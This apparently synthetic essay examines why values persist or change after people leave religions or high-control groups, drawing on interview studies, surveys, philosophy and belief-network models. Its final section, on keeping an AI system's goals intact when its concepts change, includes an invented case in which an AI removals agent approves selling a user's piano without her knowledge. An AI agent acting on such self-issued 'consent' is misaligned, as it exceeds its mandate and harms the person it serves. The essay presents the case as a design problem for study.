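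Other people stop caring whether God exists. Several of the Polish interviewees became indifferent to religion, and Chen and Streib found signs that religious residue gives way to a stage at which religion is irrelevant. People who become indifferent may not experience their new outlook as a replacement for anything.

### How replacement values form

Some people keep the old concept but change what it means to them. Rachel, an American in her early forties, grew up with a God she described as "the one who was pointing the finger", an image she later traced to her critical mother. A friend introduced her to a self-help method based on visualization and to the guided prayers in Churchome's app. She combined the two by picturing God telling her he still loved her whenever she blamed herself, and over time her idea of God changed. Jennifer, a German in her thirties, had feared that she did not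 believe in quite the right way and would not be saved. Churchome's teaching that faith alone is enough relieved the pressure, although she says the fear is still deep-seated.

Both women still believe in God, but they now think he wants different things from them. For Rachel, being a good Christian used to mean looking as if she "had it all together", but now it means admitting her weaknesses. Nothing in the goal of De Blanc's corridor agent determined which translation was right. Rachel and Jennifer, however, could judge a theology by whether it helped or harmed them. Their concern for their own well-being did not depend on either idea of God, and it helped them decide which one to keep. Kovac chose these two interviews from 19 because they were especially detailed and open, so they show that people can reinterpret God in this way but not how often they do.

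A value can also stay the same while the reason for it changes. A former member of Westboro who still believes in racial equality, for example, needs a reason that does not depend on scripture. To document such a change properly, a researcher would have to ask people for their reasons before and after they left, but interviews with leavers usually start too late. Jennifer's case comes close to documenting one. Faith has always been her foundation, but according to Kovac, she prefers her new theology because it helps her, not because she has concluded that the Bible supports it. The new reason could matter later, because someone who values their faith for calming them could in principle replace it with something more calming. That replacement would make no sense to someone who values their faith because it saves them from hell.

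People also take on the values of a community they join. Churchome's head pastor, Judah Smith, talks openly about his problems with anger and preaches that people feel closest to God when they are weak. In the church's small groups, members discuss their failures at length. Rachel, who used to hide her problems at church, now tries to take off her "mask" as often as she can. But she had listened to the church's prayers every day for more than two years before moving to Seattle and becoming involved. The church may have taught her to value openness, or it may have attracted her because she already wanted to be open.

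The change is larger when people leave a group that is cut off from the society around it. Ben-Gurion University's *Leaving A Demanding Religion Can Mirror the Psychological Challenges of Migration* describes a survey of 781 former members of ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities. The researchers compare leaving these communities to moving to another country. If the comparison holds, former members' values should also shift towards those of the society they enter, as migrants' values do.

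Other people react against what they were taught. Many of the former Muslims in Cottee's study went through a period of excess with alcohol, sex or pork, which Cottee calls "Pigging Out". Pork matters in this way only to someone who grew up with a ban on it, so the old rule still influences what they do at this stage, but in the opposite direction. It is hard to tell from this phase what someone values in the long run, because they may be rejecting the rule on principle or just trying things they had never been allowed to try.

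The leavers who were more liberal than people who had never been religious may show a more lasting reaction, though Petrova calls the evidence for this modest. At Churchome, the reaction has become part of the church's identity. Smith's sermons regularly make fun of churches that tell people how often to pray and what not to wear, and Kovac calls the result "continuous deconversion". Members define what they value partly by contrast with the churches they left, so those churches still influence them.

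Finally, some people deliberately try to get rid of what they learned. Knott calls this "unlearning", a term she borrows from research on organizations, where it means discarding outdated or misleading knowledge to make room for something new. One of Cottee's interviewees struggled to resist the homophobia and misogyny he blamed on his religious upbringing. A young woman found it hard to stop using expressions such as "Inshallah" ("God willing"). Knott is not sure religious studies needs the term "unlearning", which leavers rarely use.

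Her most detailed case is Ali Millar, who grew up as a Jehovah's Witness in Scotland and wrote a memoir about leaving. Millar threw out her religious publications and modest clothes, got divorced, and married someone outside the faith. Yet when a missile brought down a Malaysia Airlines plane over Ukraine in 2014, she believed that the Great Tribulation, which Witnesses expect before the end of the world, had begun. She then had a breakdown. The expectation had been much harder to get rid of than the books, and writing about her past helped her most.

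Unlearning can remove an old attitude, but the value that replaces it must originally come from something else. The man who tried to rid himself of his homophobia, for example, must already have come to think it was wrong.

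## What former members of high-control groups keep, reject and relearn

People who leave a high-control group may have learned nearly all their standards from it, including the ones they would need to judge its teachings. *Being in-between* (Hadding, Semb and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews in Sweden with eleven people who had left such groups, seven of whom had grown up in them. They had spent an average of 16 years in the group and had been out for between one and 46 years. Nine came from mainly religious groups and two from groups built around an ideology, which could mean politics, therapy or meditation.

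### The in-between time

The participants had left the group physically but not psychologically. Their old worldview no longer worked in secular Sweden, and they had nothing to replace it. Hadding and colleagues call this period the "in-between time". One participant described the years after leaving as a state of shock, and some drank heavily, harmed themselves or attempted suicide. The period often passed, but the researchers found no pattern in how long it lasted.

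Participants did not lose all their old beliefs at once. One had thought everyone outside the group was evil and came to doubt this slowly, during a long period of isolation. Another felt terrible anxiety after any slightly negative remark about the group and expected to die on the spot. This person was already criticizing the group, so the fear had probably outlasted some of the belief behind it.

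Participants also found it hard to recognize their own values and feelings, because the group had taught them not to express any. One said that members who felt unwell were supposed to conclude they had sinned. Members who sensed that something was wrong would then look for the fault in themselves, as Phelps-Roper did in 2009 after her pang over Brittany Murphy's death. They learned to distrust feelings that could show them what they cared about.

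Former members did keep some things. One participant said that the group had destroyed a lot, but had also taught its members to talk to strangers and stand up for their beliefs, "even if these were almost forced opinions". This person still found the practice of defending opinions useful, but that may be more a skill than a value, since someone can be good at talking to strangers without thinking it matters. Participants also still appreciated the love and respect they had seen in the group, although members received them only if they obeyed.

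One person took many years to find another religion that felt authentic. Others described a more hopeful view of humanity and now felt guided by common sense instead of a leader. But people also learn common sense from others, and the interviews don't show who these former members learned it from.

Hadding and colleagues reported themes regardless of how many participants mentioned them, so the study can't show how often people keep anything. They recruited through Facebook and word of mouth, and acknowledge that people active in such online groups may need more support than other leavers. All eleven participants reported potentially traumatic experiences, which for some included incest, starvation or isolation as children. Abuse alone can leave people cut off from their feelings, so the participants' difficulty recognizing their values may have little to do with losing a worldview.

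### An identity laid over an older one

Some clinicians explain the difficulty differently. They think the group gives its members a second identity, which covers the first. The psychotherapist Gillie Jenkinson, who once belonged to a Bible-based group herself, illustrates the idea in *An Investigation into Cult Pseudo-Personality* (2008) with Jenny, a composite of former members.

Jenny, a teacher in her twenties who is disillusioned with her job, joins a Christian community because its members are warm and she likes its stance on the environment. They suggest a new name, Magdalene, and tell her to leave her family and old friends. When she says she is too busy to cook one evening, a fellow member turns cold and tells her she has no right to question the request. Later she gives a small huff when the leader wants breakfast, and the community beats her 40 times with a cane. From then on she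 complies. She dresses differently, becomes serious and judgmental, and eventually sleeps with men to recruit them, believing that God wants her to.

Jenkinson draws on the psychologist Margaret Singer, who wrote that members take on a new social identity. The group rewards this identity and treats it as proof of a rebirth. Other clinicians call it a pseudo-identity, and Jenkinson compares it to asphalt over soil, with the older personality still underneath. In Singer's view, the group's environment sustains the new identity, which would explain why it starts to weaken once the person leaves.

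Jenkinson prefers to call this "introjection", a term from Gestalt therapy for swallowing a belief whole without examining it. She doesn't think it is ordinary adaptation, because people who merely adapt remain coherent inside, or dissociation, in which a traumatized person splits off a part of themselves. The distinction affects treatment, because a therapist would try to reunite a patient with a part they had split off, but a swallowed belief may not be worth keeping. Jenkinson therefore wants former members to "chew over" what they absorbed, one belief at a time, and to keep what is good for them and discard the rest.

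The group had convinced one of Jenkinson's clients that her father had sexually abused her. In therapy she realized that she had no memory of any abuse. After both parents told her it had not happened, she gave up the belief and returned to her earlier view of them. An accused father's denial is weak evidence, but whether the abuse happened is a question of fact. Jenny has no such fact to check when she wonders whether to go on judging people harshly. She decides to stop because a nonjudgmental attitude fits her own view of Christianity better. She needs another value to examine this one, and Jenkinson assumes that the older personality can provide it.

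There are reasons to doubt that people recover in quite this way. Jenny is a composite, so her story can illustrate the account but not test it. Nobody measured the personalities of Jenkinson's clients before they joined, and the clients may remember their earlier selves no more accurately than the Slovak converts seem to have done.

The account also identifies which values were imposed only after the fact. If Jenny had stayed judgmental, a therapist could say that she had not yet shed the group's influence, and if she drops the attitude, the therapist can say it was never hers. Almost any outcome would fit the account without some way to tell in advance which values a group has imposed.

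Members may also have held some of the group's values before joining. A researcher on minority religions writes for CREST, a British center for research on security threats, that people tend to join groups that suit them. Vegetarians, for example, are likely to be drawn to groups that teach the sanctity of animal life. A vegetarian who joins such a group and still refuses meat after leaving has held that value throughout, so it was neither imposed by the group nor recovered after leaving.

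Clinicians disagree about what recovery should produce. According to Jenkinson, some aim to restore the original identity, while the counselor Steven Hassan recommends building a new one from the most valuable parts of the person's pre-cult, cult and "authentic" identities. Hassan's approach seems more realistic for someone like Jenny, who is now in her forties and can hardly resume the life she had as a 25-year-old teacher.

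### People who grew up in the group

The idea of an older self works least well for people who grew up in the group, because they had no adult life before it. They also make up most of the people interviewed, 25 of the 35 participants across the Swedish study and two others, from Finland and Britain. Phelps-Roper grew up in Westboro, so her compassion for outsiders can't have come from a life before it.

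People who grew up in such a group have no earlier period to compare their adult selves with. The group may have suppressed a self they had as children, as a defender of the account could argue, but it is impossible to tell which values belong to that self.

Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen (2021) interviewed 18 people for their Finnish study, *Living Between Two Different Worlds*. Seven had left the Jehovah's Witnesses and five had left Laestadianism, a strict revival movement within Finland's Lutheran church. The rest came from charismatic, Pentecostal and Free Church congregations. Fourteen of the 18 had been members since birth. Interviewees said they had to relearn everything, like immigrants in a country whose customs they didn't know. One said they began to think seriously at 50 about "do I approve of this, do I approve of that". Life in the group had been easier in one respect, because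 somebody else had already answered such questions.

These participants seem to be building values more than uncovering them. Some described the process as finding their "true self", but people can feel that they have discovered a preference they have just formed.

For *Grieving the Living* (2021), Ransom, Monk and Heim interviewed six British former Jehovah's Witnesses, four of whom had grown up in the faith. Sue, one of those four, used to judge herself by how many hours she preached door to door and how often she spoke up at meetings. After she left, she "no longer had this measuring stick" and didn't know who she was. Like de Blanc's agent after its model changed, she could see what she was doing but couldn't tell whether she was doing well.

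The two participants who had converted as adults reported less trouble of this kind. Jo had been a senior nurse throughout and thought of herself as one. Sophie said that her Jewish parents had brought her up to be confident and think freely, and that she had never had problems with self-esteem. Ransom and colleagues conclude that converts, unlike people who grew up as Witnesses, can return to an earlier identity.

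The table shows why six people are too few to establish this.

| Participant | Entry | Exit | Family who left too or stayed in touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | Birth | Stopped attending | Mother and brothers |
| Sue | Birth | Expulsion, return, then resignation | Husband |
| Claire | Childhood | Two expulsions, then left by choice | Two of her children |
| Joanne | Childhood | Expulsion | Two sons |
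| Jo | Conversion at 27 | Stopped attending | Daughters |
| Sophie | Conversion at 20 | Two expulsions | Parents and both children |

The three people who struggled most with their identity had grown up as Witnesses, but the elders had also expelled all three at some point. John grew up as a Witness too, but he left by choice, with his mother and a brother, and adjusted comparatively well. Sophie had an earlier identity to return to, yet her second expulsion ended in a psychotic breakdown and a stay in hospital. How people left may therefore matter as much as whether they grew up in the group.

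A simpler explanation for why converts cope better is that they still have ties outside the group. Björkmark and colleagues point out that people who join as adults often still have family and friends outside, whereas those born into a group may lose everyone. Jo had her profession and Sophie had her parents, so both might have recovered just as well without an earlier personality to return to.

### Losing everyone at once

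Jehovah's Witnesses are supposed to cut off anyone the elders expel, including their own children and parents. All six British participants were being shunned when Ransom and colleagues interviewed them. One of them, Sue, compared it to having everyone she knew board a jumbo jet that went down over the Atlantic, except that they were all still alive and getting on with their lives. In Finland, people from groups without official shunning described quieter forms of exclusion, and every participant said they felt condemned and like an outcast.

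Shunning makes it hard to tell what losing a worldview does by itself. Joanne, who still firmly believed when the elders expelled her in 2013, nearly drank herself to death. Sue, who was "101% JW" when she was first expelled, felt that she was nobody. Much of what these studies describe as a loss of identity can evidently happen to people who still believe. Joanne lost her beliefs later, and she came to hate the religion because of the shunning.

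Jo's experience was nearly the reverse. She had stopped believing by the time she left in 1993, but her son did not begin to shun her until 2011. She missed her best friend badly at first, but said that leaving had not affected her sense of who she was. The comparison suggests that losing people does more damage than losing beliefs, though this conclusion is tentative because Jo had never felt that she belonged among the Witnesses.

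Participants in all three studies said that finding new people helped, as we would expect if losing people causes much of the harm. Björkmark and colleagues think new relationships play a vital part in forming a new life and a new understanding of oneself. Claire, who first faced expulsion at 15, found help decades later in Facebook groups for former Witnesses. Sue left before such groups existed and said that having no one to talk to was one of the hardest things. One Swedish participant credited trauma therapy with saving their life, but thought the support of other former members was at least as important.

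New relationships can comfort people and also change what they believe and value. Someone who thinks all outsiders are evil can learn that this is false by getting to know a few. New friends can pass on their values, much as a congregation does to a convert.

It is less certain that everyone needs new relationships to rebuild. The Swedish and British researchers recruited largely through Facebook, and the Finnish ones mainly through an organization that supports people harmed by religious communities. These methods would rarely reach someone who had rebuilt their life alone. Recovery could also come before the new relationships, because a person who feels better and trusts others more will find it easier to make friends.

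### The dispute over coercion

Clinicians who speak of a pseudo-identity usually hold that the group created it by manipulation. Many sociologists of religion disagree, and their best-known evidence comes from Eileen Barker of the London School of Economics. She studied the Unification Church, whose members the public called "Moonies" after its founder, Sun Myung Moon. In the 1970s some parents believed that the church had brainwashed their adult children and that the children would never leave without help, so they paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap them.

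Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, recalls following more than a thousand people who attended the movement's residential workshops around London in 1979. The brainwashing supposedly happened at these workshops. About 90% of the attendees did not join, and most of the rest left of their own accord within two years. Her later research found that a large majority of the first generation to grow up in the movement had also left.

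The figures refute the claim that nobody could resist these techniques or recover from them, but they don't show that the workshops had little influence. One in ten is a sizable share for a movement that expected members to work long hours selling flowers and to marry a stranger, although those who agreed to attend were presumably interested already. A weekend or a week at a workshop is also very different from the years of threats and beatings in Jenny's story.

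Leaving can also be common even when it brings heavy losses. Ransom and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of over 35,000 Americans in which 66% of those raised as Jehovah's Witnesses no longer identified as such. The group shuns people who leave, which evidently doesn't keep most of those raised in it from leaving, but may well determine what they lose.

The sociologists also question the stories leavers tell. Barker found that members describe a group's good points, its opponents describe the bad ones, and the media pick whatever is most shocking. According to the researcher writing for CREST, people who leave on bad terms tend to remember the group more negatively, especially if those around them already disapprove of it. The sociologist James Richardson adds in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that brainwashing is a convenient explanation for almost everybody, because it blames the group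 and relieves everyone else of responsibility. The explanation may still be true, but its convenience is a good reason to look for other evidence.

On the other side of the debate, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki tested whether leavers are unreliable witnesses. Kent and Lindquist's *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* describes his study of 105 people who had left new religious communities, 176 who still believed, and 109 members of nonreligious communes. The leavers' answers were no less consistent than those of the other two groups. This counts against the idea that leavers are especially muddled or careless, but a person can also tell a mistaken story consistently, particularly one they have told many times.

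Stephen Kent's own research on Scientology is stronger in this respect because it doesn't rest on leavers' memories alone. He studied the Rehabilitation Project Force, an internal program he considers brainwashing, and compared former members' accounts with court decisions and Scientology documents. None of the former members he interviewed had gone through deprogramming. His criteria for brainwashing include forcible confinement, physical coercion, humiliation and forced confessions. Kent argues that such programs serve to retain members, not recruit them. If so, Barker's workshop figures aren't relevant to his claim, since they mostly concern people who never joined.

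Lorne Dawson, a critic of Kent, accused him of political bias and of relying too much on hostile former members, but left open whether his facts were right. Kent and Lindquist are parties to this dispute and tell it from Kent's side. They concede that researchers often fail to say whether "brainwashing" means what a group does to people or the state people end up in. Documents can show that a program confined and humiliated its members, but they are much weaker evidence of what happened to the members' values.

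American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognizes lasting disturbances of identity after "prolonged and intense coercive persuasion", and mentions recruitment by sects as a possible cause. This supports clinicians who say coercion can change or unsettle a person's identity, but it doesn't imply that a false identity has covered a true one.

Clinicians also get a skewed picture because they mostly meet people who want help. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 232 Italian psychologists, nearly half of whom had seen clients involved in abusive groups. The psychologists mainly described members as vulnerable and suggestible, and many had learned about the subject largely from non-academic sources. Tinelli and colleagues say research does not support the idea that everyone who joins already has a mental disorder.

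The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kent and Lindquist report that Barker later interviewed a convicted terrorist who had been groomed to be a suicide bomber, and concluded that social influences had controlled her mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree". Barker also thought that something similar might happen in some closed communities. On the other side, Janja Lalich, a sociologist who spent years in a political cult, does not claim that members lose their free will. She uses the term "bounded choice" to mean that members choose, but only among the few options that the group's beliefs and rules leave open.

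In terms of bounded choice, Jenny may instead have wanted to do God's will both before and after she joined, and slept with recruits because the community had convinced her, partly by beating her, that God required it. Members of Westboro similarly picketed funerals out of what they took to be love for their neighbors. If that is right, some of the behavior that seems to come from an imposed personality comes from values the person already had, combined with fear and false beliefs. When Jenny stops believing what the community told her about God, she can give up the behavior and still want to do God's will.

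## Why some values outlast the beliefs that supported them

Unlike Jenny, who still believes in a God whose will she can try to do, the Belgian leavers no longer believed in God at all. Yet they rated helping the people around them almost as highly as believers did. Many people would not expect this. The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done with religion* reports a 2019 survey in which 44% of Americans, and 45% of people across 34 countries, said that belief in God is necessary "to be moral and have good values". Some philosophers have also doubted that there can be moral values without God.

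### Whether morality needs God

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that people who give up the Christian God lose their right to Christian morality. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), he mocked the novelist George Eliot, who had lost her faith as a young woman but kept a strict sense of duty. He argued that Christianity is a system that assumes only God can know what is good for human beings. In his view, this makes Christian morality a command that nobody may question, and the command has no authority without God. English moralists believed they knew good and evil by intuition. Nietzsche thought these intuitions came from centuries of Christianity and that the moralists had forgotten this.

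Nietzsche expected Christian values to outlast Christian belief for a while, so surveys that find kind former believers don't refute him. He denied that they still have a good reason to be kind. His argument succeeds against someone who thought kindness was good only because God commanded it. But a believer can also help a hungry person because that person needs food, and that reason doesn't depend on God. Concern for others doesn't seem to have originated with Christianity either, since people in most of the countries where researchers have used Schwartz's questionnaires rank benevolence high. Nietzsche could answer that he was attacking the more specific idea that the weak matter as much as the strong, which benevolence scores barely measure.

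In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued more narrowly that the moral "ought" made sense while people believed in a divine lawgiver, because it referred to what God's law required. When they stopped believing, the word kept its force but no longer made sense, as if people still spoke of "criminals" after abolishing and forgetting criminal law. The former Muslims who feel uneasy about pork may be an example, if they still feel that it is forbidden without believing in anyone who forbids it.

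Anscombe suggested that people stop calling acts "morally wrong" and call them unjust or untruthful instead. Her argument therefore threatens rules that take the form of commands more than it threatens values such as honesty. One reply is that "ought" can acquire a new sense. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon later proposed that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected. Former believers who accept this can still call cruelty wrong, but they would probably have to give up the ban on pork.

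A much older argument implies that the value of kindness never depended on God's will. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. Philosophers now usually ask the same question about God and goodness. If God commands kindness because it is good, it would be good without the command. If it is good only because God commands it, cruelty would have been good if God had commanded it.

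The philosopher Robert Adams replied that goodness depends on God's nature, not on what God happens to will. For Adams, being good means resembling God, who is loving, so cruelty could never have been good. But even if Adams is right, people can recognize goodness without knowing what it consists in, just as they recognized water long before they knew it was H₂O. Someone who stops believing in God can therefore still see that kindness is good. Neither argument gives that person a reason to keep a rule whose only justification was God's command, such as not working on the Sabbath.

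### Five explanations and their predictions

People may also keep a value for causes that have little to do with reasons. In his interview with the John Templeton Foundation, Van Tongeren said that religion provides a mental framework that is hard to shake, that it leaves habits behind, and that people who leave often keep much the same community. Some of his friends are no longer religious but still pause before a meal, as if waiting for someone to say a blessing. His account overlaps with several of the five explanations considered here:

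- Independent supports: the person had several reasons for the value and lost only one of them.
- Habit or identity: the person has acted on the value for so long that it is now routine, or part of who they think they are.
- Temperament or family: the value came from the person's character or upbringing and never depended on the doctrine.
- Social reward: the people around them still approve of the value.
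- Inertia: nothing supports the value any more, but it takes time to fade.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for someone who leaves a fairly conservative religion and stops believing in God.

| Explanation | Tradition | Conformity | Benevolence | Politics | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent supports | Falls | Falls somewhat | Stays | More liberal where scripture was the main reason | Soon after belief goes, then little |
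| Habit or identity | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays conservative | Slow, and slowest after long practice |
| Temperament or family | Already low | Already low | Stays as it was | Already fairly liberal | None due to leaving |
| Social reward | Follows new company | Follows new company | Stays | Follows new company | When company changes |
| Inertia | Stays, then falls | Stays, then falls | Stays, then falls slightly | Conservative, then more liberal | Steady fading |

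The "already low" explanation assumes that people whose temperament fits a religion poorly are more likely to leave it. The explanations can also be true at the same time, or apply to different values. A man might keep volunteering out of habit and vote differently because of his new friends.

### What the surveys can tell apart

Benevolence is the value people most want to know about, but it is the least useful for choosing between the explanations, because they all predict that it will stay high, at least at first. Even if the Belgian leavers had lost everything that religion had added, they would have ended up only slightly below believers. Personality doesn't help much either. Saroglou and colleagues found no significant difference in agreeableness between believers, leavers and the never-religious, as we would expect if kindness came from temperament and had nothing to do with religion.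 But they measured each trait with only two questions, so they could have missed a small difference.

The findings on tradition are more informative. In Belgium, valuing tradition and conformity was associated with current belief in God, not with a religious upbringing. This fits the idea that values weaken when they lose a supporting belief, and it is evidence against the idea that habit sustains them. It is weaker evidence against inertia, because Saroglou and colleagues didn't ask when people had stopped believing, and any lingering attachment to these values could have faded before the study.

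The small residue of tradition and conformity among Americans who left religion seems to favor habit or inertia as the explanation. However, those who still believe in God may not have lost the belief that supported these values. *New research shows God-believing 'nones' align closely with religious Americans* (Gayman, 2026) makes this more plausible. It reports Schwadel's finding that, among Americans without a religion, those who believe in God are far more likely than the others to share the policy preferences of religious people. Belief in God may therefore matter more than identifying with a religion, though a conservative temperament could also explain why someone keeps both the belief and conservative policy preferences.

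The Hong Kong results are harder to reconcile with independent supports. As the leavers' belief that religion is good for people weakened, their attachment to tradition fell no further than other Christians' did. Temperament or family explains this better, since the leavers were less attached to tradition from the start. But Hui and colleagues found that emotional stability was the only one of the five main personality traits that predicted who would leave. If temperament explains the leavers' values, it must be a part of temperament that the personality questionnaire didn't measure.

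The clearest result is in politics. Young Americans who left a religion shifted to liberal views, with no sign that their old views lingered and then faded. This counts against habit, inertia and temperament as explanations of political views. It fits both social reward and the loss of scripture as a reason for conservative positions. None of these five explanations predicts that leavers will become more liberal than people who were never religious. Explaining that requires a different process, a reaction against the old religion.

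The evidence on fading is weaker. Young leavers' moral concerns appear to fade over time, which could reflect inertia but could also reflect habit, because those who had been out longest had also practiced least. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that people valued security more immediately after terrorist attacks, but that the increase was gone five months later. If values generally return that quickly when nothing sustains them, a residue that lasts for years probably has some continuing support. However, a childhood in a church may have a more lasting effect than one frightening event.

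Some of what people keep after leaving a religion looks like habit or inertia, because they have no reason to want it. Van Tongeren and colleagues chose to study lingering beliefs in hell and the devil because people who leave might be eager to drop them. Friends outside the religion are also unlikely to reward a fear of hell. But these are beliefs rather than values, and values may fade differently.

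Spirituality is a subtler trace of religion. The Belgian leavers rated its importance at 4.10 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.77 for believers and 3.50 for the never-religious. A religious upbringing predicted higher ratings even after adjustment for current belief, age and gender. More spiritual leavers cared less about power, while more spiritual people among the never-religious cared more about excitement and pleasure. Saroglou and colleagues suggest that the leavers' spirituality may be left over from their religious education. That could reflect habit or family influence, which a single survey can't separate.

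Social reward is hardest to test because researchers rarely record who leavers spend their time with. Even secular societies may reward some religious attitudes. Macquarie University's *Atheists have a soft spot for God, new study shows* describes research in which people in eight fairly nonreligious countries, including Sweden, Japan and the Czech Republic, intuitively favored religious belief over atheism. But people who approve of belief may not approve of tradition or obedience. The fall in conformity among the Hong Kong converts also counts against social reward.

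### Values as parts of a network

The idea of independent supports depends on the assumption that beliefs and values are connected, so that changing one puts pressure on others. Some researchers model these connections as a network in which each belief is a point and each connection has a strength. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of such models, distinguishes changes that make a person's own beliefs more consistent from changes that come from other people.

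Dalege and van der Does (2022), in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs to explain belief change*, combine the two by including what people think others believe. Each belief has a value b between −1 (complete disagreement) and 1 (complete agreement). The tie between beliefs i and j has a strength ωᵢⱼ, which can be negative. The inconsistency, or dissonance, of belief i is

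Hᵢ = Σⱼ ωᵢⱼ · |bᵢ − bⱼ|

and the probability that the belief changes to a particular new value is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔH))

where ΔH is how much the change would increase dissonance. A change that lowers dissonance is therefore more likely. β measures how strongly the beliefs depend on one another, and it rises when people pay attention to them.

An invented example shows how independent supports would work. A believer's benevolence is tied to three beliefs, each with a strength of 0.3: that God commands it, that other people need help, and that her friends admire it. Her attachment to tradition is tied to God's command with a strength of 0.6 and to her friends' approval with a strength of 0.1. All these beliefs and both values start at 1, and β is 2. Then her belief in God's command drops to −1.

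| Value | Dissonance if she keeps it | Dissonance if she rejects it | Probability of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.6 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Tradition | 1.2 | 0.2 | 88% |

Benevolence will probably survive because two of its three supports remain. Tradition probably won't, although her friends still approve of it.

The model leaves out two of the other explanations, temperament and inertia. Statistical physicists developed models of this kind, and they usually include an outside influence that pushes a point in one direction whatever its neighbors do. A kind temperament would be such an influence, but Dalege and van der Does omit it to concentrate on the ties. Their model also has no inertia. If β is zero, beliefs change at random instead of staying where they are, so the woman would be as likely to reject benevolence as to keep it.

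Dalege and van der Does tested the model on 979 Americans, who answered questions about genetically modified food or childhood vaccines four times over about a month. Partway through, most of them read a message about the scientific evidence that the food or vaccines were safe. People whose beliefs were more inconsistent were more likely to change them later, and the changes tended to reduce the inconsistency. This supports the general idea, but the researchers estimated the ties between beliefs from the whole group and assumed they were much the same for each person. The political psychologist Mark Brandt objects to that kind of assumption in Grossmann (2022), *How we connect our political beliefs*. Two opinions can go together in a population even though many people see no connection between them. Brandt instead asks individuals how likely someone who holds one opinion is to hold another.

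### Experiments that change one belief

A more direct test is to change one belief and see whether related beliefs change too. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) gave people one of four newspaper opinion pieces, or none, then asked them 16 questions about all four topics. The pieces were about transport funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street, and all criticized government waste or interference. The researchers ran the experiment with two samples of the public and one of 2,181 "elites", such as congressional staff and journalists.

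The pieces shifted opinions on their own topic by 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the sample, and opinions on other topics by 0.02 or less. Across all three samples, this indirect effect was about 1.4% as large as the direct effect, and the data are compatible with anything from −8% to 6%. Opinions on other topics barely moved even among the elites, whose opinions on different topics were clearly correlated. Correlations between a believer's values and beliefs are therefore poor evidence that the values depend on the beliefs.

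Another of their experiments comes closer to religion. They asked 1,087 Americans whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. Respondents whose question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions" agreed more, by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. Their answers to later questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer did not differ detectably from the other respondents' answers, although opinions on these issues were correlated. But the added words may only have made it a different question, without changing anyone's mind about religious freedom, in which case there was no change of opinion that could have affected the later answers.

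Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, describes a similar failure and says researchers often leave such results unpublished. In that study, detailed in the preprint *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, 2,414 Americans received facts about income inequality and social mobility. The facts changed only the beliefs they addressed, even when participants read that the two issues were connected.

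Two larger experiments had the opposite result. *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint* (Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt, 2022) first surveyed about 3,000 Americans per experiment and used their answers to map how political attitudes were connected. The experiments then changed some participants' attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking. Other attitudes changed too, usually more if they were closer on the map to the one targeted. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt had registered their predictions in advance, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. Coppock and Green averaged over all the other topics and could have missed a small effect on the most closely related one, but this doesn't explain why answers to closely related questions about religion didn't change.

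If independent supports help values last, well-connected attitudes should also be harder to change. *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes* (Brandt and Vallabha, 2023) reports three experiments that tested this with 890 conservatives and two groups of about 1,300 liberals. Well-connected attitudes were no harder to change than others. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, but the researchers argued against the attitudes themselves without removing what supported them.

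All these experiments made small changes to political opinions, whereas someone who loses their faith may think about little else for years. In Dalege and van der Does's model, that much attention would raise β and make inconsistencies harder to tolerate. Some connections between beliefs might also slow change. In Hui and colleagues' conversion study, converts kept believing in fate, although most churches reject the idea. The researchers suggest that this belief may be so embedded among others that it takes more than three years to change.

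A person's values may depend more on identity than on individual opinions. In *What is central to political belief system networks?*, Brandt, Sibley and Osborne used seven waves of a New Zealand survey and found that people's attachments to political groups and labels were more central to their belief networks than their positions on issues. If religion is similar, giving up the label "Christian" could unsettle a person's values more than giving up a single doctrine.

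If changing one opinion doesn't lead people to change related ones, it is puzzling that elites' opinions are so consistent. Coppock and Green suggest that elites stay consistent because other people criticize them when they aren't. The same could happen in a church, where members notice when someone's opinions don't fit together. According to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, people sometimes attend to their own consistency and sometimes to other people's views. Someone who leaves a church but keeps its view of marriage may feel little pressure to change that view until a new friend asks why they still hold it.

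## Methods for carrying an AI system's goals into new concepts

People who build AI systems would like to decide in advance what should happen to a system's goal when its concepts change, because they can't rely on a friend to ask the system why it still holds an old value. De Blanc proposed matching old and new states by how they behave, and other researchers have since suggested several other approaches.

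An invented example shows how the methods differ. A booking system has an instruction to act only with "the user's consent". When its designers wrote this, the user was a person who read a request on a screen and clicked "approve". Years later, Maria tells her personal AI agent to organize her move to Lisbon for under €3,000. Her agent passes the job to an AI removals agent, which sends the booking system two requests labeled "approved by user". One is to hire a van for €900, and the other is to sell Maria's piano because shipping it would exceed the budget. Maria doesn't know about either request.

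The change is partly a refinement, because "the user" has split into Maria and two agents. It is also an expansion, because the designers never considered approval given without the person's knowledge. De Blanc's method would probably count the removals agent's approval as consent, since the system receives the same message as before and its actions have the same immediate effects.

### Finding what plays the old role

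Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks that if X turns out to consist of Y, people who valued X should by default value Y in the same way. In *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, he imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should value that motion as they valued warmth, rather than conclude that warmth doesn't exist and value nothing in its place.

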